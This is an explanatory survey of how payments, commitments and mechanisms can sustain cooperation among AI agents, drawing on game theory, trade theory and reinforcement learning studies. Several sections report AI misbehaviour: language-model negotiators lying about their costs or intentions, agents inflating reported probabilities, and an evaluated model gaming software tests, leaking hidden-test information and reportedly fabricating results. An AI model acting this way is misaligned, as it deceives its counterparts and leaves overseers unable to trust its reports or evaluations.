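Sauerberg and Oesterheld mainly ask how hard it is to calculate the leader's best commitment. With two players and no private information, a computer can do it efficiently. With three or more players and only one leader, the problem is NP-complete, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. It becomes manageable again if the leader can send the others signals that depend on its move.

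### Payments for sticking to a plan

With Liu and colleagues' self-enforcing transfers, a payer promises each recipient a single amount for following an agreed plan, rather than making a separate offer for every combination of moves, as players can in Jackson and Wilkie's model.

This makes contracts much shorter. Ten agents with two moves each have 1,024 possible combinations of moves. If every agent could promise every other agent a different amount for each combination, the contracts would have to specify 92,160 payments. Liu and colleagues' contracts need only 90, one from each agent to each of the others.

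The payments must at least match what a recipient could gain by departing from the plan (the stability condition), and no payer may promise more than it could lose from such departures (the compatibility condition). The compatibility condition applies to every group of recipients, not just to each one separately. A payer can work out its limit from its own payoffs, without knowing what the recipients would gain.

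Liu and colleagues illustrate these conditions with a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 1 and the other gets 0. If each player promises the other 0.4 for cooperating, a player that defects alone gains 0.4 from the game (1 − 0.6) but loses the 0.4 payment, so the plan is stable. Each player would lose 0.6 if its partner defected, so a promise of 0.4 is also within the limit. When both cooperate, the payments cancel and each keeps 0.6.

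Even when both conditions hold, a player may gain by changing its promise and its move together, as noted earlier. Liu and colleagues' example is a modified game:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 0.6 to A, 0.6 to B | 0.4 to A, 0.55 to B |
| **A defects** | 1 to A, 0 to B | 0.5 to A, 0.5 to B |

Only A gains by defecting when the other agent cooperates, so suppose B promises A 0.4 for cooperating. If both cooperate and B pays, A ends with 1 and B with 0.2. If B withdraws its promise but still cooperates, A defects and B gets 0. If B keeps its promise but defects, it gets 0.55 − 0.4 = 0.15. Either change alone leaves B worse off, but if B makes both, it gets at least 0.5 whatever A does.

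A can't solve the problem by paying B. To leave B with at least 0.5, A would have to promise at least 0.3. But B's defection would lower A's payoff by at most 0.2, so A would rather withdraw the promise. So no payment plan can make mutual cooperation a Nash equilibrium of the whole game, including the stage in which players make promises. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only if we treat each player's promise and move as the choices of two separate agents with the same payoffs, which seems a poor description of a single program that can plan both at once.

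Liu and colleagues prove that side payments can support any plan with the largest total payoff in games made up of separate two-player interactions. They also give an efficient way to find an approximate equilibrium, though it might not have the largest possible total, which can be too hard to find. In simulations with 64 players, two standard learning algorithms reached higher totals with payments than without them. With 256 players, calculating the payments increased the running time from about 145 seconds to 153.

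### What an all-or-nothing mediator adds

A mediator can prevent the double deviation by combining moves and payments in a single offer. It announces how each player should move and what each should pay or receive, with the payments adding up to zero. Each player then either accepts the whole offer, which commits it to its assigned move, or declines and gets none of the benefits.

A player should accept an offer that gives it at least as much as it could guarantee itself whatever the others do. In the modified game, each player can guarantee itself 0.5. The mediator can therefore propose that both cooperate and neither pays anything, which gives each of them 0.6. Liu and colleagues prove that such a mediator can support the largest total payoff in any game with finitely many players and moves.

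The mediator needs far more power here than an escrow holder does, because it must be able to control the agents' moves. With that control, it needs payments only to divide the gains, not to prevent defection. In the game with a temptation payoff of 11, each agent would accept any offer worth at least 3, so the mediator could give 11 to one agent and 3 to the other. The agents' owners should therefore care who writes the offer, since the writer can favor one agent.

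The guarantee also depends on what happens if a player declines. Liu and colleagues assume that the others will then do whatever hurts that player most, even if it hurts them too, but acknowledge that this threat isn't credible. The prisoner's dilemma is an exception, because each agent wants to defect anyway. In other games, an agent might do well to decline because it expects the others to pursue their own interests rather than punish it. Calculating the worst that the others could do is also NP-hard in general, so Liu and colleagues offer an easier approximation that lets the others coordinate their moves.

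### What happens when people make the offers

Most experiments on people, including Andreoni and Varian's, have tested simple offers to pay for cooperation. In *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Charness, Fréchette and Qin (2007) also let players choose binding payments for each other's cooperation. They found that people cooperated much more with these payments than without them, and that mutual cooperation was most likely when both players offered the same, sufficiently large amount.

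In a prisoner's dilemma, both players move at once, so it is hard to tell whether someone defects because the payment is too small or because they expect the other player to defect. *Contracting in the trust game* (Bracht, 2010) avoids this problem by having the players move in turn. An investor either keeps 2 points, leaving an allocator with 0, or invests them. If they invest, the allocator either splits the proceeds, 4 each, or keeps all 8. The total is 8 in both cases, so investing is efficient even if the allocator doesn't share.

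Before the investor decides, the allocator can make a binding offer to pay the investor for investing. A selfish allocator will keep the proceeds, so a selfish investor needs at least 2 to invest. In theory, the allocator should offer 2, or 3 if it thinks the investor might refuse when investing and not investing are worth the same. With an offer of 2, the investor ends with 2 and the allocator with 6.

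Bracht divided 240 participants equally among four versions of the game, in which the largest possible offer was 0, 1, 2 or 3. Participants played five rounds without offers and then ten rounds of their assigned version, changing partners after every round. By the fifth round, only 32.5% of investors were investing and 6.7% of allocators were splitting the proceeds.

| Largest possible offer | Investors who invested in rounds 6–15 | Allocators who split the proceeds |
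|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fell quickly to about 1/3 | About 2/5 |
| 1 | About 1/2, falling in the last two rounds | About 1/3 |
| 2 | About 1/2 | About 1/10 |
| 3 | Rose to about 4/5 | About 1/10 |

When the allocator could offer enough to make investing worthwhile, the participants reached the efficient outcome about two-thirds of the time. A maximum offer of 3 worked much better than a maximum of 2. An offer of 2 leaves a selfish investor no better off, and an investor who dislikes unequal payoffs might reject it because the allocator would end up with three times as much. An agent that deals with people should therefore probably offer more than the smallest amount that works in theory.

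The payments also seem to have made allocators less willing to share. Bracht interprets this as evidence that financial incentives can crowd out people's tendency to cooperate. However, the groups already differed in how often they invested during the first five rounds, when everyone was playing the same game, which makes the comparison between versions less reliable.

Bracht's design also doesn't test the main problem in this section. Only the allocator could make an offer, and it could pay only for investment. Nobody could cancel another player's offer or use a promise to commit to defecting, so the two-thirds success rate may be too optimistic for agents that can write any contract.

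## What if an agent lies about its costs or about what it did?

A bonus has to be larger than the recipient's temptation to defect, and so far we have assumed that everyone knows how large that temptation is. In practice, an agent can exaggerate its cost of cooperating, lie about what it will do if nobody pays, or claim a bonus for cooperation that never took place.

### A cost that only B knows

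Suppose A gains 5 if B cooperates, and cooperating costs B either 1 or 4, with equal probability. Only B knows which. Cooperation produces a joint gain either way, averaging 2.5.

If A pays whatever cost B reports, B always reports 4. When its true cost is 1, B gains 3 by lying, whereas it would only break even by telling the truth. A therefore does no better by asking for B's cost than by simply offering 4.

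A can do better with a single final offer. Assume that B accepts if it breaks even. An offer of 4 always succeeds and leaves A with 1. An offer of 1 succeeds half the time and leaves A with 4 when it does, for an average of 2. A therefore offers 1, and half the time they miss a deal that could have benefited both. A would offer 4 only if it thought the chance of a low cost was less than 1/4.

A platform could instead fix the bonus at 4.5 and let each agent accept or refuse. Both agents accept regardless of B's cost, so B has no reason to lie about it.

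| | A's average payoff | B's average payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pays the cost that B reports | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| A makes a final offer of 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A platform fixes the bonus at 4.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

Any fixed bonus between 4 and 5 is efficient here. But A gets much less from it than from making its own offer, so A will avoid the platform if it can deal with B elsewhere. Liu and colleagues' payers can use their own payoffs to work out the most they should promise, but not the least that B would accept.

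If A and B deal repeatedly, B has another reason to hide a low cost. If B's cost is 1, it loses nothing by refusing an offer of 1, and if A then concludes that B's cost is 4, B can gain 3 from every later deal.

An agent can also gain by lying if it is free to ignore the recommendation it then receives. In an example from *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* (2026), two agents produce data at a cost of 1 per unit and swap equal amounts. Agent 1 gets 100 if it ends up with at least 10 units, and agent 2 gets 20 if it ends up with at least 8. If both report this honestly, the mechanism recommends that they produce 6 and 4 units, and agent 1 ends with 94. If agent 1 claims that data is useless to it, the recommendation changes to 0 and 8. Agent 1 then produces 5 units anyway, swaps them for 5 of agent 2's, and ends with 95. Agent 2 ends with 12 instead of 16.

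### When A's gain is hidden too

Now suppose only A knows its own gain, which is equally likely to be 2 or 4.5, while B's cost is still 1 or 4. Cooperation is worthwhile unless A's gain is 2 and B's cost is 4. No fixed bonus works in all the worthwhile cases, because A won't pay more than 2 when its gain is 2, and B won't accept less than 4 when its cost is 4.

Perhaps the bonus could depend on what both agents report. To see why this fails as well, consider what each could gain by lying:

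- If B's cost is 1 and it reports 4, it cooperates only when A's gain is 4.5, which is half the time. The bonus must then average at least 4, or an agent whose cost really was 4 would refuse to take part. Lying therefore brings B at least (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, and honesty must bring it as much.
- If A's gain is 4.5 and it reports 2, B cooperates half the time and A pays at most 2 on average when it does. Lying therefore brings A at least (4.5 − 2)/2 = 1.25.

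Each agent has this opportunity half the time, so honesty requires a combined average payoff of at least (1.5 + 1.25)/2 = 1.375. Efficient cooperation creates only (3.5 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 1.25, so an outsider would have to supply the missing 0.125.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved a general theorem of this kind for a buyer and a seller. Their values for an object are independent, and each can fall anywhere within a range that overlaps the other's. A mechanism, meaning a set of rules that turns the traders' reports into a decision and a payment, cannot then achieve every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy, if honesty is an equilibrium and taking part is voluntary. (Voluntary here means that a trader who already knows its own value never expects to lose by taking part.)

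The theorem also covers ordinary haggling. A mediator could ask the traders for their values and then make the moves they would have made themselves. If a trader could gain by lying to the mediator, the traders' original strategies couldn't have been an equilibrium.

But this result holds only if the ranges have no gaps. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an exception that amounts to B's cost being 1 or 4 and A's gain being 0 or 3. Cooperation is worthwhile only when the cost is 1 and the gain is 3, so a fixed bonus of 2 is enough.

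Suppose A's gain and B's cost are private information, and each can be anything from 0 to 12, with every value equally likely. Cooperating whenever A's gain exceeds B's cost would create an average net gain of 2. By Myerson and Satterthwaite's formula, the smallest subsidy that makes this possible is also 2. Without a subsidy, the best mechanism produces cooperation only when A's gain exceeds B's cost by at least 3. This loses 44% of the worthwhile deals but only 16% of the total net gain, because the lost deals are the least valuable.

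A simple bargaining game can do as well as that mechanism. Chatterjee and Samuelson studied a game in which a buyer and a seller each name a price at the same time and split the difference if the buyer's price is higher. In one equilibrium, B asks for 5 when its cost is 3, and A offers about 4.3 when its gain is 5. So they fail to agree, although cooperation would have created a net gain of 2.

### What honest reports cost

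Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism (VCG), honesty is each agent's best choice whatever the other reports. If A's reported gain exceeds B's reported cost, B cooperates, A pays B's reported cost, and B receives A's reported gain. Suppose A's gain is 9, B's cost is 3, and both report honestly. A pays 3 and B receives 9. If B reported a cost of 8 instead, it would still receive 9. If it reported 10, the deal would fall through and B would lose its net gain of 6.

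A pays 3 and B receives 9, so someone else has to supply the other 6. This subsidy equals the joint gain, so it averages 2 when gains and costs range from 0 to 12. The agents can also collude to exploit it. If A reports a gain of 12 and B reports a cost of 0, A pays nothing and B receives 12, which they can split afterwards.

D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet found a mechanism that is efficient without a subsidy, but Myerson and Satterthwaite point out that some agents who already know their own costs would expect to lose by taking part. Owners might still accept the mechanism if they signed their agents up before knowing which tasks would arrive. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* also cites many results showing that trade becomes almost efficient as the number of buyers and sellers grows.

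A fixed price may be the most practical choice for two agents with no subsidy. According to *On the Optimal Fixed-Price Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (2023), fixed prices are the only budget-balanced mechanisms in which each side does best by being honest, whatever the other does. If gains and costs range from 0 to 12, a fixed bonus of 6 achieves an average net gain of 1.5 out of a possible 2.

A fixed price won't always do so well, and it doesn't guarantee any particular share of the gain from cooperating. Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker (2026) report in *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* that a well-chosen fixed price achieves at least about 74% of the highest possible welfare when the two values are independent. But welfare includes whatever the seller keeps if no trade takes place. If B could earn 100 elsewhere and A would gain 101 from B's help, failing to agree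 loses less than 1% of the welfare but all the gain from cooperating.

Babaioff and colleagues show that both traders can sometimes do better if the mechanism destroys part of the buyer's payment instead of passing it all to the seller. This works only if the mechanism also decides partly at random whether a trade goes ahead, and even then it can't guarantee a fixed share of the possible gains.

### Do language models misreport?

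Language-model agents sometimes lie about their costs. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) describes a seller that would have accepted $1.29 but called $1.95 a "fair price". In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a seller run by Claude Sonnet 5 made a false claim about its cost, which was 22.4, and rejected a final offer of 26 from a buyer run by GPT-5.1. The deal would have given the seller 3.6 and the buyer 0.6, but both ended with nothing. These are individual conversations, so they don't show how common such lies are.

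Agents may lie less when they can't gain from it. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested procedures that pair participants according to their ranked preferences. In the Boston mechanism, which can reward false rankings, agents that misreported got better matches. Agents mostly told the truth under two mechanisms in which lying can't help.

However, rules that make honesty the best choice don't guarantee that an agent will be honest. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested two models in a VCG-style auction. One bid its exact value in all 30 trials. The other did so in only 1 of 30, although its bids were usually close and the item always went to the right bidder. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) notes that people in laboratory experiments also systematically misbid in auctions where honesty is best, and do better in a clock auction,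 where the price changes step by step and bidders only decide when to drop out.

In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six agents each found material for a query and reported how likely it was to be relevant, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the rules rewarded agents for being among the two selected, they raised their reports by 0.218 on average, and 95.8% of the eligible agents crossed the cutoff for selection.

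Rewarding accuracy reduced the average exaggeration to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed the cutoff. Under the scoring rule, the penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration, so the penalty for overstating a probability by 0.1 is only 0.01 (before scaling). An agent just below the cutoff can gain much more than that by being selected.

Zhou and colleagues therefore cancelled the benefit of being selected and charged each agent for the loss its selection caused the others, as VCG does. Only 0.8% of agents then crossed the cutoff, compared with 75.3% when the rules rewarded only accuracy. In both tests, a tool calculated the agents' expected payoff from each possible report, so the results don't show that agents could work out the best report themselves. The method doesn't address collusion or budget balance.

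### Paying agents not to cause harm

Suppose agent C plans to use a shared server in a way that would gain it 1 and cost agent A 5. If A pays C 2 to hold off, both are better off. Agent B has no use for the server and would lose 1 by occupying it. But if A pays 2 to any agent that announces a plan to use the server, B can announce one too and collect the payment.

With ten agents like C, the offer prevents losses of 50 and costs A 20. Each agent like B that applies costs A another 2, so if more than 15 of them apply, A would do better to pay nobody. An owner that can copy its agent could create all of these extra applicants itself.

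Such false announcements are plausible. According to *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), language-model agents playing a sustainability game made false declarations about what they intended to do. Explicitly permitting deception made this worse, while giving agents a reputation based on their past actions made the deception less effective.

A threat is more dangerous if B can bind itself to carry it out. If B commits to a program that will occupy the server unless A pays 4, A would rather pay than lose 5, so B never bears the cost of carrying out the threat. The driver's promise to pay 20 in Geffner and colleagues' game of Chicken works similarly. Their cap on promises would help here only if B couldn't bind itself elsewhere.

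A could pay agents only for reducing their use of the server below a fixed baseline, such as their use before A announced the offer. B wasn't using the server, so it would get nothing. But newcomers have no earlier record. If A measured a newcomer's use over its first ten days, B could occupy the server for those ten days at a cost of 10, then collect 2 a day for holding off and be in profit from the sixth day of payments. A fixed baseline also excludes agents like C if their need for the server is new.

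Another option is to refuse payment to any agent that would lose by carrying out its threat. B then has no reason to make a threat, provided that it knows about the policy and believes A will stick to it. If an agent has already committed itself to carrying out its threat, A loses 5 by refusing, compared with 4 by paying. Even if the policy deterred no threats, A would lose less by refusing than by paying 4 each time, as long as agents carried out fewer than four in five threats. Refusing is better still if it deters some of them.

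To apply this policy, A has to distinguish agents like B from agents like C. A useful test is whether the agent would cause the harm even if A couldn't pay it. In the two-move example, B would take anyway, because taking brings it 2 more than sharing, so a bonus for sharing isn't a ransom.

A could also reimburse only costs it can verify. C might show what it pays to rent another server, while B has no such bill. But some costs leave no record, such as a missed opportunity, and B's owner could send B an inflated invoice from another company it controls. A therefore needs an independent estimate of the cost, such as the market price of a similar server. For agents with a long history, a fixed baseline seems safer, because it doesn't depend on anything they say after the offer appears.

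### When the check makes mistakes

Even if everyone knows B's cost, somebody has to establish whether B cooperated. Suppose B gains t by defecting. If B cooperates, the check wrongly denies it the bonus with probability m. If B defects, the check wrongly awards the bonus with probability w. With a bonus of x, B expects (1 − m)x from cooperating and t + wx from defecting, so it cooperates when

x > t/(1 − m − w).

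In the two-move example t is 2, which gives these results:

| Cooperation that the check misses (m) | Defection that the check misses (w) | Bonus must exceed | A's average payment at that bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 2 | 2 |
| 20% | 0% | 2.5 | 2 |
| 0% | 20% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 20% | 20% | 3.33 | 2.67 |
| 0% | 50% | 4 | 4 |

Both errors raise the required bonus equally, but only missed defections raise A's average payment. When the check misses some cooperation, A promises more but pays less often, so its average payment stays at 2, though an agent that dislikes risk would still want extra. A gains 4 when B shares, so if half of all defections pass unnoticed, no bonus can make both agents better off.

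False accusations do more damage when a bonus is paid in the last round and any earlier defection cancels it. In the repeated example, two agents that always cooperate go through 28 checks before round 15. If 2% of checks wrongly report a defection, there is a 43% chance that the bonus is wrongly cancelled.

The formula also assumes that B can't influence the error rates, which may be too optimistic. When METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model sometimes exploited bugs in the tests or used forbidden strategies. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that detailed the expected answer.

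METR estimated about 11.3 hours when it counted these attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement and notes that the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. According to R&D World, OpenAI also acknowledged that the model sometimes cheated on tasks and fabricated research results.

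METR didn't offer the model a bonus, so its results don't show how agents respond to side payments. But if A had paid for every passed test, the same behaviour would have earned the model bonuses for work it hadn't done. A should therefore estimate w from agents that are trying to fool the check, because successful cheating may be much more common than honest mistakes.

### Audits and witnesses

A can replace a cheap, unreliable check with an expensive, accurate one that it uses only some of the time. Suppose an audit always discovers whether B shared, and A pays the bonus x unless an audit finds that B took. If A audits with probability q and B forfeits a deposit of F when caught, B shares when q(x + F) is more than 2. With a bonus of 2.5 and no deposit, A must audit more than 80% of the time. Adding a deposit of 20 lowers this to about 9%.

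Zhou and colleagues used audits differently. An agent received the part of its payment that depended on the outcome only if an audit took place, and they scaled that part up to compensate. With audits 10% of the time, that part is ten times as large. The average incentive is unchanged, but the variance of the payments was 15 to 30 times as high as with constant audits. In more than half of the rounds, no agent faced an audit. An owner with little cash might reject such an arrangement even if it was fair on average.

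A cheaper alternative is to ask the agents. If A pays a bonus of 2.5 only when it confirms that B shared, A will always deny that B shared. A could instead give the 2.5 to a mediator in advance, and the mediator would pass it to B if A confirms and destroy it otherwise. A loses the 2.5 either way, so it gains nothing by lying.

But the agents can again bargain over the report. If B takes and then gives A half the bonus for confirming that B shared, B ends with 7 + x/2 instead of the 5 + x it would get by sharing. B therefore shares only if x is more than 4, but A continues only if x is less than 4, so no bonus works if the agents can make this deal.

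Independent witnesses are harder to bribe, and they can also reduce errors. Suppose a witness is wrong 10% of the time, whatever B does. The bonus must then exceed 2.5, and A's average payment is about 2.25. If A pays only when two independent witnesses both confirm that B shared, the chance of missing real sharing (m) rises to 19%, but the chance of wrongly confirming it (w) falls to 1%. The bonus must still exceed 2.5, but A's average payment falls to about 2.03.

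Two witnesses that run on the same language model may make the same mistakes, which would remove most of this advantage. The witnesses also need a reason to tell the truth. Paying them whenever they agree would reward two witnesses that always said "shared" without looking. Peer prediction methods are more careful ways of scoring witnesses against each other when nobody can check the answer directly.

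### Refunds, tips and honest advice

Sometimes only B knows the quality of what it offers. Suppose B charges 2 for a batch of articles that is equally likely to be worth 3 or nothing to A, and sending the batch costs B 0.5. B profits from any sale, so A can't trust its recommendation. A expects a benefit of only 1.5 and refuses to buy. If B makes a binding promise to refund the 2 for a worthless batch, it loses 0.5 by selling one, so A can trust its recommendation.

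*Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (Geffner, 2026) studies when such promises work. A sender learns some fact and sends a message to a receiver, who then chooses an action that affects both. Before the sender learns the fact, one or both players can promise payments that depend on the fact and the action. They can promise to pay each other, as with a refund or a tip, or to destroy money.

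The receiver can't be sure of gaining by promising payments, because there is always an equilibrium in which the messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. It then gets no more than it would by choosing without advice. A sender has more power because it can compensate the receiver for taking the action that is best for the two of them on average.

If both can make promises, the result depends on who goes first:

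| Who commits first | Worst equilibrium | Is there always an equilibrium with the largest total payoff? |
|---|---|---|
| Both at once | Can be worse than without payments | No |
| The sender | As good as the best single action, chosen without advice | No |
| The receiver | Can be worse than without payments | Yes |

In one of Geffner's games, the fact is L or R with equal chance, and the receiver chooses action 0 or 1:

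| | Action 0 | Action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **L** | 4 to sender, 4 to receiver | 0 to sender, 0 to receiver |
| **R** | 4 to sender, 0 to receiver | 0 to sender, 2 to receiver |

Without payments, the receiver always chooses action 0, and the average total payoff is 6, the largest possible. If both agents commit at the same time, the sender may promise to destroy 5 and the receiver 12 whenever the fact is R and the receiver chooses 0. The sender then reports the fact honestly and the receiver chooses 1 when it is R, which lowers the average total to 5. Neither agent gains by changing its promise, because the receiver would then stop listening and the other agent's promise would still apply. The average total can fall as low as 2 if the receiver commits first, but it can't fall below 6 if the sender does.

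But in other games, letting the sender commit first can rule out improvements. In one such game, the players always disagree about which action is better. The sender gets 3 from its preferred action, and the receiver gets 2 from the other. The best total is 3, but the players can exceed the 2.5 they would reach without payments only if the receiver commits first.

Agents that mainly want to avoid a bad result should therefore let the better-informed agent commit first. If they can reliably settle on a good equilibrium, they may do better when the less-informed agent commits first. Both conclusions hold only if someone verifies the fact after the receiver has acted.

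## Do agents trained by reinforcement learning learn to pay for cooperation?

An agent trained by reinforcement learning learns only from rewards it has received. A bonus therefore has no effect until the agent happens to behave in the way that earns it, whereas an agent that reasons by backward induction can respond to a bonus it has never received.

This affects which bonuses work. In theory, a bonus paid only in the last round can sustain cooperation throughout the repeated example, as long as any earlier defection cancels it. But two untrained agents that choose every move by tossing a coin will both cooperate in all of the first fourteen rounds only once in about 268 million games (4¹⁴), so they will almost never discover the bonus. With a bonus in every round, each agent earns one about every second round.

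A further problem is that a payment reduces the payer's reward immediately, but the partner changes its behaviour only after training on many such payments. Standard reinforcement learning evaluates a move by the reward that follows in the same episode (one play of the game from start to finish), so the payment usually looks like a pure loss.

### Gifts with no conditions

The simplest approach is to give agents an extra move that hands over some reward and see whether they learn to use it. *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lupu and Precup, 2020) tests this in Harvest, a simulated orchard where ten agents get 1 point for each apple they collect. Apples grow back at a rate that depends on how many are left nearby, and never grow back where agents have picked them all. Agents can also fire a beam that removes another agent for 25 steps. A gift is worth 1 point, split among all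 the agents in range.

Lupu and Precup compared three rules for gifts. Under the zero-sum rule, the giver loses the point it gives away. Under the other two, gifts come out of a separate budget that the agent can't use for itself. The budget is either 40 points per episode or 1 point for every two apples the agent collects.

Only the zero-sum rule helped. Under the other rules, and without gifts, the agents overharvested and their returns collapsed between roughly episodes 1,500 and 3,500 of training. Agents under the zero-sum rule recovered from a small dip almost at once and reached their best performance around episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes before the others.

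However, the agents may not have been paying each other for restraint. They couldn't tell each other apart, and their actions were private, so they would have had trouble rewarding a particular agent for leaving apples on the trees. The zero-sum agents also started removing each other with the beam earlier in training, which is how agents without gifts eventually learn to protect the orchard.

Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) prove in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* that zero-sum gifts add no new equilibria in pure strategies (those without random choices) to a game played once, because an agent always does better by making the same move without giving a gift. Such gifts therefore can't make mutual cooperation an equilibrium in a prisoner's dilemma played once.

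They might still help agents choose between equilibria that already exist. Wang and colleagues tested this in the Stag Hunt, where two players each choose to hunt or to forage. Each gets 2 if both hunt, and a forager always gets 1. A lone hunter loses 2, 6 or 10, depending on the version. When the loss is 6, hunting is worthwhile only if the other player hunts at least 87.5% of the time. The table gives the share of 1,024 training runs that ended with everyone hunting, when agents could give gifts of 10:

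| Version of the Stag Hunt | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Lone hunter loses 2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| Lone hunter loses 6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| Lone hunter loses 10 | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Loses 6, three players | 7.8% | 12.1% |
| Loses 6, four players | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| Loses 6, ten rounds | 0.0% | 19.7% |

Gifts helped most when hunting was risky, but even then about four in five runs failed. Wang and colleagues explain the benefit by saying that gifts early in training make hunting less risky. This can't fully explain the benefit in the one-round games, because B receives A's gift whether it hunts or forages, so the gift doesn't make hunting more attractive to B. The benefit must depend on how the agents learn, and it might not appear with another learning algorithm.

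The ten-round version doesn't test whether gifts can keep cooperation from breaking down when agents know which round is last. Hunting together is an equilibrium even in a single round, so an agent whose partner hunts in round 10 gains nothing by stopping. The agents also observed only their partner's latest move, so they couldn't count rounds.

### Anticipating how the partner will learn

A payer could learn more effectively if it accounted for how its payments change its partner's future behaviour. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) built such an agent, LIO, in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*. LIO has a policy, which chooses its moves, and an incentive function, which sets how much it pays each of the other agents for their actions.

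Training repeats four steps. The agents play an episode with the current payments. Each recipient then updates its policy, treating the payments as part of its reward. The agents play again with their new policies. Finally, each payer adjusts its incentive function based on how the payments changed the recipients' policies and how those changes affected the payer's own reward from the game.

In a single round of the repeated example, suppose B cooperates with probability θ and A pays B x for cooperating. Cooperating costs B 3 whatever A does, so after one learning step of size s, B's probability of cooperating becomes

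θ′ = θ + s(x − 3).

Raising x by 1 therefore raises θ′ by s. B's cooperation is worth 7 to A, since A gets 7 instead of 0 if A cooperates and 10 instead of 3 if A defects, so the extra point of payment is worth 7s to A in the next episode. In larger games, both parts of the agent are neural networks, and the training program works out the same effect by calculus.

Yang and colleagues tested LIO in a game called Escape Room. One of two agents can get 10 points by leaving through a door, but only if the other agent pulls a lever, which loses that agent 1 point. Ordinary learners never learned to cooperate. When they were given an extra move for paying each other, they cooperated in some runs but not in others. LIO agents consistently came close to the best total of 9, with one agent paying the other to pull the lever. In a version with three agents, two of whom had to pull the lever, LIO agents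 came close to the best total of 8.

LIO also did well in Cleanup, where apples grow only if an agent clears waste from a river. One agent learned to clean while the other collected almost all the apples and paid the cleaner. Their combined reward approached that of two agents trained centrally to maximize the total.

In the prisoner's dilemma, whether an LIO agent learned to cooperate depended on its partner. Yang and colleagues used a version in which the agents' combined payoff is −2 if both cooperate, −3 if one defects and −4 if both do. Two LIO agents learned to cooperate with each other. But when an LIO agent played with an ordinary learner, it defected and paid its partner to cooperate, and their combined payoff was close to −3. This is the offer that undermines cooperation in Jackson and Wilkie's model, and the LIO agent learned to make it on its own.

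LIO agents can also change what they pay for during training. Yang and colleagues periodically tested the apple collector from Cleanup with scripted partners. For most of training, it paid a partner that cleared waste much more than one that fired the cleaning beam and missed. After 40,000 episodes, it was paying for misses too. Yang and colleagues suggest that the collector may have forgotten the difference because its regular partner had stopped missing. An agent that learns to pay a competent partner might therefore be easy for a newcomer to exploit.

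LIO also requires the payer to know or estimate its partner's policy, observations and rewards, and to know that the partner is still learning. Yang and colleagues' decentralized version estimated the policy from the partner's behaviour and solved Escape Room more slowly. LIO cannot influence a partner whose training is finished and whose policy doesn't respond to payments.

### When payments cost the payer

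LIO's training program penalizes the incentive function for what it gives away, but it doesn't deduct the payments from the reward that trains the payer's policy. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) also notes that LIO's payments aren't taken from the payer's own reward. Sun, Pieroth and colleagues write in *On Learning Stable Cooperation in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with Paid Incentives* that agents can therefore create new value by paying each other, and that the payments can exceed what the cooperation is worth.

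Sun and colleagues deduct every payment from the payer's earnings. In the example above, raising x by 1 gains A 7s but now costs it about θ, because A pays only when B cooperates. A therefore raises the payment if 7s is greater than θ and lowers it if 7s is smaller. With s = 0.05, A raises its payment while B cooperates less than 35% of the time and lowers it once B cooperates more often, after which B starts to defect again.

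Sun and colleagues study two agents that start out identical and play without a known end. They prove that, with the payoffs of the repeated example, lasting cooperation requires 7s to be at least 1, where s is the learning rate divided by 1 − δ. The 7 is what an agent gets from mutual cooperation minus what it gets from cooperating while the other defects, so other payoffs can give a different number. If δ is 0.99, the learning rate in this example must be at least about 0.0014.

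This condition depends on the agents' training as well as on the game. Reducing the learning rate could end cooperation even if the payoffs stayed the same, because A looks only one learning step ahead. If A kept paying 3.5 until B cooperated every time, it would gain 7 − 3.5 = 3.5 in every later round, however slowly B learned. Yang and colleagues suggest letting the payer look several steps ahead, which would reduce this problem but require more computation.

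Agents can also pay each other according to a fixed protocol instead of learning how much to pay. In *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024), neighbouring agents exchange acknowledgement tokens that count as reward. The method, MATE, needs only local communication and produced significantly more cooperation than earlier payment methods in three social dilemmas. The experiments also included agents that departed from the protocol and messages that failed to arrive, both likely problems in practice.

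The designer still has to choose what a token is worth. In the repeated example, a token worth 3.5 would be enough, but it would be too small if all the payoffs doubled. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) addresses incentives when rewards change.

### Contracts that bind everyone who accepts

In the methods so far, each agent decides only its own payments. *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024) adds a contract that can require payments from every agent. Before the game starts, one agent proposes a contract from a fixed set, and the others accept or reject it. If they all accept, the program transfers reward between the agents whenever the contract's conditions are met. If any agent rejects it, they play the original game.

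Haupt and colleagues prove that every subgame-perfect equilibrium of this larger game has the highest possible total payoff if the set of contracts is rich enough and everyone can observe the full state of the game. The theorem applies to Markov games, in which the current state and the players' moves determine the probability of each possible next state.

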